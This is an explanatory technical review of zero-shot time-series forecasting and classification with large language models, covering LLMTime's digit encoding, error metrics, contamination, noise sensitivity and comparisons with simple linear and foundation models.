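# Zero-shot time-series forecasting and classification with large language models: the evidence and its explanations

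## Forecasting, classification and what "zero-shot" means

Zero-shot time-series forecasting with large language models means giving a model a list of past measurements and using its continuation as a forecast, without training it on data of that kind. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly on text, typically with billions of adjustable parameters; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In zero-shot classification, the model labels the measurements instead of continuing them. Researchers have tried both on road traffic, share prices, medical records and artificial sequences, comparing the results with those of rules of thumb, statistical methods and neural networks built for time series. Published scores are often hard to compare because "zero-shot" is used for systems with very different training.

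### The two tasks

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one or more quantities over time. For example, a roadside sensor that counts passing vehicles every hour produces 168 numbers a week. The counts are low at night. On working days they peak at about eight in the morning and again in the late afternoon, while Saturday and Sunday each have a single, flatter peak.

Forecasting means predicting the next H values of the series, where H is called the horizon, from the values so far. An hourly forecast of tomorrow's traffic has H = 24. History-only forecasting uses only the past values of the series. Some systems also accept covariates, which are other quantities that help predict the target, such as rainfall or the dates of school holidays.

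In classification, each example is a whole series, and the answer is one of K labels. Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification*, give the usual formal setting, in which the researcher splits a dataset of labelled series, each with one or more channels, into a training set and a test set. For the road sensor, each example might be one day of counts, labelled "accident" or "no accident".

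### How a language model continues numbers

An LLM processes text as tokens, the pieces that software first cuts the text into. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Forecasting", which splits into "Fore", "cast" and "ing". Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns that index into a vector of numbers. The number 520 may be one token or several, depending on the model.

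The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The text can be a series of numbers, such as "310, 520, 480,", and the numbers the model adds can serve as a forecast. LLMTime, the best-known early method, works this way. Repeating the process with random picks gives different continuations, and the variation among them provides a rough idea of how uncertain the forecast is.

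LLMs can also take on a new task from the prompt alone, with no change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Fang and colleagues use the term strictly, to mean that the prompt contains solved examples. For instance, it might give ten days of counts with their labels, then an eleventh day without one. They point out that forecasting papers often use "context" to mean only the history of the series, which contains no solved examples. This looser usage can mislead because, as Chen and Wang note, conditioning on a history does not demonstrate any particular learning mechanism. They also note that the theory that treats in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian inference rests on assumptions that a single, drifting series may not meet.

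### Measuring the error

The simplest score for a forecast is the mean absolute error (MAE): take the gap between forecast and outcome at each step, ignore its sign, and average. Suppose the week of traffic counts runs from Wednesday to Tuesday, and a model has to forecast four hours of the following Wednesday morning. The obvious rival is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values of the last full season. If the season is one day, that means copying Tuesday. (All the counts here are invented.)

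| Hour beginning | 7:00 | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's actual count | 330 | 500 | 470 | 380 | |
| Model's forecast | 300 | 460 | 500 | 370 | |
| Model's error | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 310 | 520 | 480 | 350 | |
| Seasonal naive error | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Whether an MAE of 27.5 vehicles is good depends on how busy the road is. To compare series of different sizes, Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) sets out a seasonal form, which divides the MAE by Q, the average of |y(t) − y(t − m)| over the past data, where m is the length of the season. Here m is 24, so Q is the average absolute difference between each hour's traffic and the traffic at the same hour a day earlier.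 The week contains 144 such pairs. If these differences average 50 vehicles, a high figure because traffic drops from Friday to Saturday and rises again from Sunday to Monday, the model's MASE is 27.5 / 50 = 0.55.

The model's MASE is below 1, which means its error is smaller than the naive rule's error on past data. But on this morning the naive rule has a MASE of 20 / 50 = 0.40, so copying Tuesday's counts would have given a better forecast. A model that is less accurate than the naive rule on the same data has no practical use as a forecaster, even if its MASE is low.

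The same thing happens with real data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ran thirteen forecasting methods on seven groups of series. Seasonal naive had a MASE of 0.822 on monthly Wikipedia page views and 2.405 on daily exchange rates. An automatic exponential-smoothing method scored 0.941 on the Wikipedia series, which is worse than seasonal naive even though it is below 1. On hourly weather, the best model scored above 1, at 1.043, but clearly beat seasonal naive (1.359).

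Many benchmarks therefore report a relative MASE, which is the model's MASE divided by that of seasonal naive on the same test data, so seasonal naive always scores 1. In the traffic example, the model's relative MASE is 27.5 / 20, or about 1.38. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, compute this ratio for each of 78 groups of series and take the geometric mean. Seasonal naive is a simple baseline, but models don't always beat it. On their test series, selected to be hard for specialised forecasting models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse than seasonal naive at medium and long horizons when given only the history.

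MASE also has weaknesses. Its value depends on the choice of m, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that scores from datasets with different horizons are not comparable when Q comes from one-step forecasts. It can also become extremely large on series that hardly change, because Q is then close to zero. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 47 series included hydroelectric output from a part of Denmark with essentially no hydropower, and this series pushed the average MASE of two neural models into the millions before they removed it.

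A forecast can also be a range of possibilities, which is usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better, as with MAE and MASE. *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS*, from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, explains that for a forecast made of samples, the CRPS is the average distance of the samples from the outcome minus half the average distance between the samples. Suppose three runs of a model predict 480, 500 and 540 vehicles for the eight o'clock hour, and the count is 500. The distances from the outcome average 20. The distances between samples average 26.7 over all nine ordered pairs, including each sample paired with itself. The CRPS is therefore 20 − 13.3 = 6.7. Although the formula subtracts the distance between samples, spreading them too widely still worsens the score, and samples of 300, 500 and 700 would give 44.4. With a single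 sample, there is no distance to subtract, so the CRPS is the absolute error.

Classification needs a different score, because plain accuracy can make a poor classifier look good when one label is rare. Suppose five out of 100 days of traffic have an accident. A classifier that always answers "no accident" is right on 95 days. A second classifier that flags eight days and catches four of the five accidents is also right on 95 days, but it is far more useful. The F1 score distinguishes them by combining precision, the share of flagged days that had an accident (4 of 8, or 0.5), with recall, the share of accidents caught (4 of 5, or 0.8). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives the second classifier 0.62 and the first 0. With more than two labels, researchers commonly compute F1 for each label and average the results.

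### Systems that share the name "zero-shot"

Suppose three research groups all report a zero-shot forecast for the road sensor, meaning that none of them trained anything on its counts.

The first group enters the counts as text into a frozen LLM, a language model whose parameters have not changed since it was trained on text. Any skill in the forecast must come from that training and the 168 numbers in the prompt.

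The second group also starts from an LLM but adds an adapter, a trained component that turns a time series into inputs for the LLM, or the LLM's outputs into a forecast. Time-LLM is a well-known example. The adapter is trained on time series, perhaps electricity demand or traffic from another city, so "zero-shot" means only that it wasn't trained on the target dataset. Even if the LLM stays frozen, a good score may be due as much to the adapter's training as to the LLM's training on text.

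The third group uses time-series foundation models (TSFMs) instead of text-trained models. Developers pretrain these networks on a large and varied collection of time series, and users apply them to new series without further training. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a current example, a Google model with 330 million parameters trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. Each token is a patch of 32 consecutive values, so the week of traffic fills just over five tokens. For each future step, the model predicts nine quantiles, from the value that the outcome should stay below 10% of the time to the value it should stay below 90% of the time. It also accepts covariates. Amazon's Chronos is closer to a language model. It sorts values into numbered bins, treats the bins as a vocabulary and trains a language-model architecture on the resulting sequences. But it learns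 forecasting from time series, so its success is not evidence that training on text helps.

TSFMs set the standard for LLMs to meet. On GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, Chen and Wang report that three recent TSFMs had quantile-forecast errors 0.485 to 0.516 times those of the seasonal naive method. For the best of the older statistical and neural methods they list, the ratio was 0.816.

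Even specialists use these labels loosely. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) includes LLMTime and Time-LLM in its list of 22 published TSFMs. "Zero-shot" is used even more loosely in classification. Fang and colleagues show that a "zero-shot" test of a TSFM usually means freezing the model, extracting its internal representation of each series, and training a separate classifier on the labelled training set of the target data. They reasonably object that this is training, and that the score depends on which classifier the researcher picks. Their own model, TIC-FM, takes the labelled examples as context instead, so it needs no separate classifier. However, they still train a small component of its main version on the benchmark's training sets, and a system with labelled examples in its context counts as few-shot in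 this report.

### What evidence the system could use

In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) propose a way to sort these cases. They treat "zero-shot" as a claim about what information the system could use before and during the test, as well as a claim that its parameters weren't updated on the target series. They distinguish three main sources of information: the text training of a frozen LLM, pretraining on time series, and retrieval from an external memory.

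Retrieval adds information that was in neither the parameters nor the prompt. A retrieval system for the road sensor would search a store of old series for stretches that resemble the past week and pass them to the forecaster, often together with what happened next. TS-RAG looks up pairs of a past window and its continuation, then blends the continuations into its forecast. TimeRAF and Cross-RAG differ mainly in how they search and how they weigh what they find. None of these systems updates its parameters on the target data, so all of them can count as zero-shot, but a store that happens to hold data from a neighbouring road for the same week gives a large advantage.

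For mixed systems, Kong and colleagues classify the configuration that produced the score, regardless of the model's family. If retrieved examples materially shape the forecast, the configuration is classed as retrieval. If not, any pretraining on time-series forecasting puts it in the second class, and only an unchanged general-purpose LLM used solely through its prompt belongs in the first. Under this rule, an LLM with a trained adapter is grouped with the TSFMs, and its text training counts as a secondary source. The rule seems right for judging whether text training alone is enough, but determining how much that training contributed takes an experiment that removes or replaces the LLM.

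They also ask every paper to disclose a minimum:

- the main source of evidence, any other source that matters, and where the pretraining or retrieval data came from;
- how the numbers reach the model: encoding or prompt, scaling, usable length of history, and horizon;
- what exactly the score measures, a single forecast or a distribution, and by which metric;
- everything available at prediction time, including covariates, text and retrieved series;
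- the computing budget, such as model size and number of samples.

An author can report most of this in a paragraph, but a researcher who uses a commercial LLM cannot report where its pretraining data came from.

### Contamination

If the traffic counts were public and the LLM's training data included the file, its forecast may come partly from memory. Contamination is the presence of test data, or of the outcomes to be predicted, in a model's training data. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) describes it as turning an apparent zero-shot forecast into prediction on familiar data. LLMs can also learn outcomes from prose, since newspapers and reports describe how prices and growth rates later changed. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that modern language models had memorised outcomes they were supposed to forecast, which is a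 serious problem for tests on market data.

Outsiders can seldom rule out that a model's training data included the test data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. Copied numbers are also harder to detect than copied text because, as *It's TIME* (2026) points out, a column of values has no obvious meaning by which a person or a similarity filter could recognise it.

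Published lists of training data are of limited help in checking whether a model has already seen a test dataset. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on the 22 models they studied and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Datasets' names, scales and sampling rates also change between collections. For example, one set of electricity records is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. An hourly traffic dataset appears to have been in both the training data and the reported test data of the original TimesFM.

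Information about the test period can leak into the training data even when the test series is not included. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without training on it. When the model trained on bus, train and road data that stopped before the test period, its MAE was 439. When those data also covered the test period, the MAE fell to 248. This was close to a worst case because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. In Meyer and colleagues' own experiment, seven of the 484 training series were stock indices that covered the crash of early 2020. This still cut the error on the unseen S&P 500 for the period up to the start of May from about 217 to 190.

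The usual remedies are to test on artificial series, which nobody can have published beforehand, or on data from after the model's training ended. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested on data from 1 January 2026 onward. Pretrained models won on five of the seven groups of series. A classical method ranked first on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from seasonal naive. They state that every model predates the test period, but this cannot be right for TimesFM-3, which was released on 31 August 2026. The main result holds without TimesFM-3. On weekly Wikipedia page views, where the pretrained models had their largest lead, the older TimesFM-2.5 still beat the best classical method by 27%.

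Wikipedia page views also made up most of the original TimesFM's training data, and the TimesFM models had their clearest edge over the Chronos models on these series. The edge was modest and comes from one domain. Chen and Wang do not count training on earlier data of the same kind as leakage, and for someone who wants to forecast page views, such training is an advantage. But the result is weaker evidence that the model would do as well on a kind of series that its training data did not contain.

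## Forecasting by writing numbers as text: LLMTime

LLMTime forecasts with a frozen LLM, adding only a short program that converts the history into text and the LLM's continuation back into numbers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* and reported that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 forecast about as well as models trained on the target data, and sometimes better. Many later studies reuse their encoding. Some have found that the original result depends heavily on which models the LLMs are compared with and on how clean the data are.

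### From measurements to text

Ordinary tokenization splits numbers inconsistently. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can change where the splits fall. Two nearly equal numbers may then have quite different tokens, which makes arithmetic and pattern-matching harder. LLMTime therefore makes every digit a separate token.

Suppose the road sensor has counted 300, 450, 520, 500 and 380 vehicles in the last five hours (invented numbers again). The method has five steps:

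1. Rescale. Pick a percentile of the history and divide every value by it. The 75th percentile here is 500, so the series becomes 0.60, 0.90, 1.04, 1.00, 0.76.
2. Fix the precision. Keep two decimals and drop the decimal point, which is redundant once every number has the same number of decimals. This gives 60, 90, 104, 100, 76.
3. Add separators. Commas go between time steps and, for GPT-3, spaces go between digits: "6 0 , 9 0 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 0 , 7 6 ,".
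4. Sample. Run the model about 20 times to get 20 different continuations.
5. Decode. A continuation that starts with "5 8" means 0.58, and 0.58 × 500 = 290 vehicles. The median of the samples at each time step is the point forecast.

LLaMA-2's tokenizer already gives each digit its own token, so LLaMA-2 receives the string without spaces, as "60,90,104,100,76,". Adding spaces made its forecasts worse. Gruver and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens lengthen the sequence without simplifying it, and may make it unlike anything in the training text.

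Dividing by a percentile instead of the maximum leaves a few values above 1. In the example, the input goes from two-digit numbers to three-digit numbers and back, so the model has a precedent for writing a number larger than most of the history. The full version also subtracts an offset before dividing.

On the Darts collection, Gruver and colleagues chose GPT-3's percentile, offset and precision separately for each series. They held back the last part of the history and kept the settings under which GPT-3 gave that part the highest probability. This adapts the method to the target series, although it changes none of the model's parameters and uses no test data. On the larger Monash collection, they used the same settings for every series.

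Spelling out digits also uses up the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held only about 300 observations, enough for a week of hourly traffic data but not a month.

### From digit probabilities to a density

Many statistical forecasters output a probability density over all real numbers, whereas an LLM gives probabilities to strings. To compare the two, Gruver and colleagues treat each string as an interval. With n digits after the decimal point in base B, the possible numbers divide the line into bins of width B^−n. If the model gives bin k the probability p_k, and this probability is spread evenly over the bin, the density inside it is p_k divided by B^−n. Taking logarithms gives

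log p(x) = log p_k + n log B.

Suppose the next count turns out to be 290, which is 0.58 after rescaling. The model gave a probability of 0.5 to "5" as the first digit, 0.4 to "8" after that, and 0.9 to a comma next, which ends the number. Then p_k = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. With n = 2 and B = 10, log p(x) = −1.715 + 4.605 = 2.89, which corresponds to a density of 18. (A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit, and these bins are only 0.01 wide.)

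Converting this to vehicles adds a rescaling term to the formula, log(1/500) = −6.215. The log density is then −3.32, which is a density of 0.036 per vehicle. Dividing the probability of 0.18 by the bin's width of five vehicles, from 290 to 295, gives the same density. A normal distribution centred on 290 would also have this density at 290 if its standard deviation were about 11 vehicles.

Building a number digit by digit lets the forecast have several separate peaks. If the road may be either flowing or blocked, the model can split its probability between a first digit of 1 and a first digit of 9, with little in between. A single bell curve would put its peak in the gap. Gruver and colleagues checked this by training small networks on 200 samples from each of several awkward distributions. Writing the numbers as digits worked as well as or better than standard density estimators. The experiment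 supports the digit format but does not show whether an LLM will put its peaks in the right places.

### The tests of 2023

Gruver and colleagues used three public collections of time series.

| Collection | Data used | LLMs | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darts | 8 single series, last 20% of each held out | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | ARIMA, a Gaussian process, and the neural networks TCN, N-BEATS and N-HiTS |
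| Monash | 19 datasets | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | published scores of 12 methods |
| Informer | 5 datasets with many channels, last 96 or 192 steps held out | LLaMA-2 70B | Informer, Reformer, Autoformer and FEDformer, all neural networks of the transformer type |

The LLMTime paper gives the total as 29 datasets, although the parts add up to 32. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors. Unlike LLMTime, the models it was compared with were fitted to the target data.

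LLMTime had the best or second-best average MAE on every collection. Its lead was larger on measures that score the whole forecast distribution. On Darts, it beat every rival in both CRPS and likelihood (the forecast density at the actual outcomes), on average and on almost every individual series. It also kept its advantage when only a small fraction of each history was available.

These results have several limits. The Darts series are short, which Gruver and colleagues give as one reason for the good scores, and LLMTime was not compared with the seasonal naive forecast on them. On the Informer datasets, LLMTime had a good average score, but it was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others. It also forecast each channel separately, so it could not use one channel to predict another.

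LLMTime's lead in point forecasts was modest even on Darts. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, by Yin and colleagues, includes a later comparison on the same eight series. Plain LLMTime has a lower MAE than ARIMA on five series and beats all five non-LLM methods on three. ARIMA had the lower error on monthly airline passengers (0.060 against 0.075), while LLMTime had the lower error on Australian beer production (0.026 against 0.032).

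All these scores are out of date because they compare GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 with forecasting methods that predate time-series foundation models (TSFMs), which set today's standard. Current LLMs need to be tested separately.

#### Data from after the training cutoff

Because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-3's training data, Gruver and colleagues also tested the model on three series recorded after its training cutoff in September 2021: an hourly traffic index for Istanbul from May 2023, the daily share price of the chipmaker TSMC in 2022, and daily electricity data for Turkey in 2022. The model had to predict the last 30 values of each series, and its likelihoods were similar to or better than those of the rivals.

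GPT-3 cannot have memorised these values, so the check rules out memorisation as the only source of its skill. But three series with a total of 90 test values are too few to measure how much contamination might have raised the benchmark scores. Gruver and colleagues also argue that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen the benchmark data in LLMTime's unusual format of spaced digits. This argument is weaker, since a model might recognise a familiar sequence in a new format.

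Artificial series provide better evidence. Yin and colleagues generated random curves of six mathematical types, which could not have been in any training data. Plain LLMTime had a substantially lower MAE than ARIMA on all six types, for example 0.104 against 0.123 on periodic curves and 0.100 against 0.138 on smooth ones.

#### Missing values

Real records have gaps, and most forecasting methods need them filled first. LLMTime can write "NaN" ("not a number") where a value is missing, as in "64, NaN, NaN, 49, NaN, 16, NaN". Gruver and colleagues deleted values at random and gave LLaMA-2 70B the text with the gaps marked, while the other methods received data with the gaps filled by straight lines. As more values were deleted, the other methods' likelihoods fell quickly and LLaMA-2's fell less. In CRPS, LLaMA-2 was only competitive. Some of its advantage in likelihood may come from the straight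 lines, which make a series look smoother than it is and can make a fitted model overconfident.

#### PromptCast

PromptCast, by Hao Xue and Flora Salim, was the only earlier method Gruver and colleagues knew of that forecast with an LLM without further training. Its prompt, written in English, contains the dataset's name, a sentence listing the past values, a question about the next few, and the start of an answer for the model to complete.

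LLMTime did clearly better than PromptCast on Darts in both MAE and CRPS, with both GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B. However, PromptCast also lacks LLMTime's rescaling and separated digits, so the comparison doesn't show that English wording itself does harm. Gruver and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the numbers are handled, which fits their finding that GPT-3 forecasts much better with spaces between digits.

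Others have continued to work on prompts, including Bumb, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), whose *Forecasting Time Series with LLMs via Patch-Based Prompting and Decomposition* explores ways to forecast without extensive retraining.

### Why GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3

Among base models, which have only learned to predict text, those with better general ability also made better forecasts. Gruver and colleagues compared GPT-3 models and several sizes of LLaMA and LLaMA-2, and the models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, had lower forecasting errors on Darts.

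GPT-4 broke the pattern. It was far better than GPT-3 at language tasks, but its CRPS on Darts was significantly worse. Gruver and colleagues give several reasons:

- GPT-4 has a different tokenizer, and inserting spaces no longer produces a clean stream of single digits.
- OpenAI did not let users see GPT-4's probabilities, so they could not tune the settings for each series as they had for GPT-3.
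- GPT-4 is a chat model. When they entered only the numbers, it discussed the series instead of continuing it, so they had to add instructions.
- GPT-4 had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had reported that this made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate on question-answering tasks.

These differences all occur together, so we can't tell from the GPT-4 result which of them mattered. The LLaMA-2 comparison is more informative because Meta released each size as both a base model and a chat model, with the same tokenizer. The chat versions typically had markedly larger errors. This points to the chat training itself, which teaches a model to give one good answer rather than the realistic spread of answers that a probabilistic forecast needs.

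GPT-4 could still find patterns after chat training. On noise-free mathematical functions, it did considerably better than GPT-3, though it sometimes behaved erratically. It was weaker mainly on real, random data, where its point forecasts were slightly worse than GPT-3's and its forecast ranges were much less reliable.

GPT-4 was also better at continuing a series than at identifying the function that produced it. Gruver and colleagues showed it the code for eleven functions and a series that one of them had produced, then asked it which function that was. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 did much better than chance, but it never identified three of the functions.

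### Which series are easy

Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's success to LLMs' preference for simple and repetitive continuations. If so, it should do best on series with a strong, regular cycle. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs*, tested this with LLMTime's encoding on ten real datasets. They split each series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and measured the strength of the season as

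Q_S = 1 − Var(remainder) / Var(season + remainder).

Q_S is close to 1 for a road whose traffic follows nearly the same curve every day, and close to 0 if the hour of the day explains almost nothing about the traffic. Trend strength has the same formula, with the trend in place of the season.

Seasonal strength correlated at −0.68 with GPT-4's percentage error and −0.67 with GPT-3.5's, so errors tended to be smaller on series with stronger seasonal patterns. For trend strength, the correlations were only −0.02 and −0.12. Tang and colleagues conclude that LLMs do better on series with stronger trends, but these correlations don't support that.

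The correlation between seasonality and LLMTime's errors rests on only ten datasets, and percentage errors become huge when the true values are close to zero, so one or two series can dominate it. Regular series are also easier for any method to forecast, so small errors on them don't show that LLMTime is a better choice than a simpler method.

Tang and colleagues also asked the models to state the period of five strongly seasonal series. The most common answer in ten attempts was usually right, counting multiples of the true period as correct. For two quarterly series, Australian beer and wool production, the models answered 3 instead of 4. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models were following cycles in the individual digits rather than in the complete values.

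Combined patterns are harder to forecast. On artificial series made from a straight line, one or more waves and random noise, errors grew with the number of waves. Gruver and colleagues had already found that, for a straight line plus a single wave, GPT-3 gave high probability to the correct continuation but often failed to produce it when sampling. They suggest that the model can copy an earlier value or add a constant, but has trouble doing both within the few tokens it uses for each number. GPT-4 handled such combinations more consistently.

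This limitation matters because many real series combine patterns. Road traffic, for example, has daily and weekly cycles and may also grow from year to year.

### Stronger rivals

In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued that the models LLMTime had been compared with on the Informer datasets were too weak. With the newer LLaMA-3.1 70B, LLMTime still performed about as well as Autoformer and FEDformer, as in the original study, but it did worse than more recent neural forecasters such as iTransformer and TimeMixer.

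Park and colleagues' more striking comparison used two very small linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, which compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values. They trained each model only on the history that the LLM received in its prompt. For a history of 384 steps, they took every run of 192 consecutive steps and trained the model to predict the second half of each run from the first. The trained model forecast 96 steps at a time, so they applied it twice to cover the 192-step horizon.

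These are the MAEs on three of the datasets:

| Method | Transformer readings (ETTm2) | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o beat ARIMA on two datasets and N-BEATS on all three, so the table is consistent with the 2023 results. But both linear models beat GPT-4o on all three, and they took less time to train and run than even a small LLM took to forecast. The linear models also won on all three datasets in a second test, which covered the whole test period instead of only its last window. On the transformer data, GPT-4o's error was more than twice theirs.

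The linear models had the advantage of learning from the histories of all the channels together, which gave them 4,053 training examples for the 21 weather channels, whereas the LLM was given one channel at a time. This may explain part of the gap, but a forecaster with the same data could also train on all the channels. The result is therefore a serious problem for the main practical argument for LLMTime, that it requires no model training.

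Changing the prompt or the settings did not close the gap. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made its forecasts worse on all three datasets, and including solved examples helped only on exchange rates. Doubling the history from 384 to 768 steps raised the error on all three datasets; on the transformer data, it rose from 0.232 to 0.330.

### Noise that breaks forecasts and noise that improves them

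Park and colleagues traced much of the weakness to noise. They took the mathematical functions that GPT-4 had forecast almost perfectly, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Noise this small is invisible on a graph, but it greatly increased GPT-4's errors.

They then corrupted the eight short real series from Gruver and colleagues' Darts test in three ways: adding Gaussian noise, shifting values by a constant, and replacing values with a constant to imitate missing data. The table gives the MAE.

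| Model | Original data | Gaussian noise | Shifted values | Replaced values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DLinear-S | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the original data, the best LLMs matched the linear model or did very slightly better. When the data was corrupted, the linear model's performance hardly changed, while most of the LLMs got worse by widely varying amounts. Gaussian noise made GPT-4 about 5% worse and LLaMA-3 8B over 40% worse, but did not affect LLaMA-2 7B. The last column does not test LLMTime's own treatment of gaps, because the missing values appeared as ordinary numbers instead of "NaN".

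Park and colleagues suspect that the token encoding causes this sensitivity to noise. The values 0.499 and 0.501 are almost equal, but they differ in all three decimal digits. In a noise-free periodic series, the same digits repeat in every cycle and the model can copy them, but slight noise makes the digits different in each cycle. A linear model works with the values themselves, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the forecast. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they say the exact mechanism needs more study.

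Smoothing the data before encoding them gave mixed results. One filter cut GPT-4o's error on the transformer data from 0.232 to 0.200, slightly lower than DLinear-S's, but raised the error on exchange rates from 0.360 to 0.372.

#### Adding noise on purpose

*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* proposes NLTS, a method that adds a little random noise to the history before encoding it in the LLMTime way. It repeats this with new noise each time and takes the median of the forecasts. The noise is a small fraction of the series' standard deviation, and Yin and colleagues found that fractions between 0.005 and 0.02 usually worked best. At 0.005, a milk-production series that begins 518, 473, 600 might become 520, 471, 599.

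NLTS had a lower MAE than plain LLMTime on all eight Darts series and on the three series that postdate GPT-3's training cutoff. On Istanbul traffic, its MAE was 45% lower (0.181 versus 0.330).

These numbers are hard to trust because Yin and colleagues report, for each benchmark, the best result of any LLM at any noise level. Forecasts from sampled text vary from run to run, so the best of many attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the noise does nothing. Their results on a second set of transformer readings look partly like chance. As the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.05, GPT-4's improvement over LLMTime was 23%, −2%, 11%, 29% and 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 63% at the two lowest levels and got 4% worse at 0.02. DeepSeek-V3 never gained more than 4%.

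Still, 42 of the 45 combinations of model and noise level on that dataset showed an improvement, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the baseline was a typical run. But all five noise levels for a model share the same baseline, so one unusually poor LLMTime run per model could produce the same pattern.

The results on the new data are more modest. With GPT-3.5, noise reduced the MAE by 7% to 17% on the six types of artificial curve. The preprint also used two stock-index series from May to July 2025, after all the LLMs involved had been trained. The error fell from 0.020 to 0.017 on hourly values of the Dow Jones index, and from 0.011 to 0.003 on minute-by-minute values of a Chinese index, where ARIMA's error was 0.006. The version published in July 2026 reports consistent improvements on several new real-world datasets. New data rule out memorisation, but they don't solve the problem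 of choosing the noise level after seeing the results.

Yin and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that noise helps, but it does not show this. In their inequality, the average of forecast minus target is no larger with noise than without it. This difference can be negative, so the inequality only means that noise does not raise the average forecast. If the forecast was already too low, lowering it increases the error.

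#### Whether the two findings conflict

Both studies find the same basic weakness, which is that an LLM's forecast depends too much on the exact digits in the prompt, but they handle the noise differently.

Park and colleagues corrupted a series once and ran the model five times on the corrupted version. If the altered digits caused an error, it affected all five runs, and taking the median could not remove it. Yin and colleagues drew new noise for every run, so an error caused by the digits in one version might not recur in the next, and the median can cancel some of these errors.

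The effect of noise also depends on the data. The most dramatic failure that Park and colleagues reported was on perfect mathematical curves, which follow an exact rule until noise is added. Measured series already contain noise, so they have no exact repetition to lose, and adding 1% more changes little except their digits.

On the eight Darts series, though, noise hurt most LLMs in one study and helped in the other. Park and colleagues don't give the size of the Gaussian noise they added to these series, so it may have been much larger than in the other study. A fair test would choose the noise level from the history alone, then compare the median of 20 forecasts from 20 noisy copies with the median of 20 forecasts from the original series. It should also include the linear models, because a more stable LLM forecast is of little practical use if a weighted sum of past values is still more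 accurate.

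## Chaotic and random sequences

With real data, nobody knows the correct probabilities. If a model puts the chance of a traffic jam at 30% and the road stays clear, the 30% may still have been right. With artificial sequences, the researcher chooses the rule that produces each value and so knows the correct probabilities. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, tested LLaMA-2 on such sequences and found that its probabilities generally moved closer to the correct ones as it saw more of the sequence. They took this as a sign that the model infers the rule. Later work on time-series foundation models (TSFMs) suggests that copying from earlier in the sequence could explain much of the same behaviour.

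### Comparing a forecast with the true rule

The simplest sequences in the study were Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose a road can be clear, slow or jammed. If it is clear now, in an hour it will be clear with probability 0.7, slow with probability 0.2 and jammed with probability 0.1. Liu and colleagues drew probabilities like these at random, generated a long sequence from them, and gave it to LLaMA-2 as digits, one per state, without instructions. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each digit as the next token.

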